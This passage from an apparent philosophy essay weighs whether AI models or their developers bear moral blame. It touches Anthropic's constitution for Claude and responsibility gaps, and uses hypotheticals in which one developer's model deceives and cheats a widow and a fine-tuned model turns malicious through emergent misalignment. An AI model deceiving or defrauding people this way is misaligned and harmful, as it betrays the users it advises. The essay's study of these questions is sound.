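In January 2026, Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic hopes its training will be compatible with Claude's choices being Claude's own, and it notes that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes Claude can have the kind of freedom that comes when Claude's attitudes and actions fit together and make sense, and Claude endorses them.

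This is close to Frankfurt's position. If Frankfurt is right, training doesn't prevent a model from having values of its own. If Mele's older condition is right, endorsing those values isn't enough, and it matters whether the model could shed them. A company's statement can't settle which philosopher is right. The company also has some interest in the answer, since a product with values of its own sounds more trustworthy.

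Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that Claude's agreement with the document isn't strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude is trained on it. Garnett's account of subjection to another's will explains why this caution is reasonable, since it disregards any acceptance that the subjection produced. A trained model's approval of its training may well be produced in this way. But Garnett thinks moral responsibility doesn't require independence from another's will, so a model could lack that independence and still be to blame.

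### What is left for the developer?

Hakli and Mäkelä begin their 2019 paper with the worry that nobody may be responsible for what a learning system does, because its programmers can't always predict or control it and the system itself may not qualify as a moral agent. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The worry is less serious when the people involved know about the uncertainty. *Instrumental Robots* treats it as plain recklessness to use an armed robot against enemy soldiers while knowing that nobody can predict how it will carry out the task, so whoever designs or uses such a robot is responsible if the result is bad. An unpredictable chess program doesn't raise this problem because it can't hurt anyone.

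Keshet thinks all the responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. A 2026 paper, *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, similarly assigns it to those who design a system and delegate tasks to it. On these views, Greta is to blame for cheating the widow and Colin for not reading his archive, and neither model is to blame.

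The developers' blame should be much the same if the models are responsible too, because a model's share of responsibility doesn't have to come out of its developer's. Greta planned a fraud, and she would be just as guilty if she had hired a dishonest salesman to commit it. T* doesn't help her, because it reduces only the model's blame. Colin could misuse T* more easily. It gives his model no excuse based on his intentions, so he might claim that the model is the real culprit. But he trained it on conversations he hadn't read and then let it advise people about their savings, which was no less careless if the model is guilty too.

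What Colin ought to have known also depends on when he trained the model. Before anyone had noticed emergent misalignment, a developer might reasonably have been surprised that training a model on flawed code could make it malicious in other ways. A developer who fine-tunes a model now and releases it without testing for such effects has less excuse. This affects what the developer deserves, although the model would have the same weights in either case.

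A developer's intention affects the developer's own blame. An investigator who found the two models on unlabelled drives couldn't tell them apart, and would need Greta's emails to learn that she had planned the deception. The emails would be evidence against Greta, but on the time-slice and life-history views they would not be evidence about what her model deserves.
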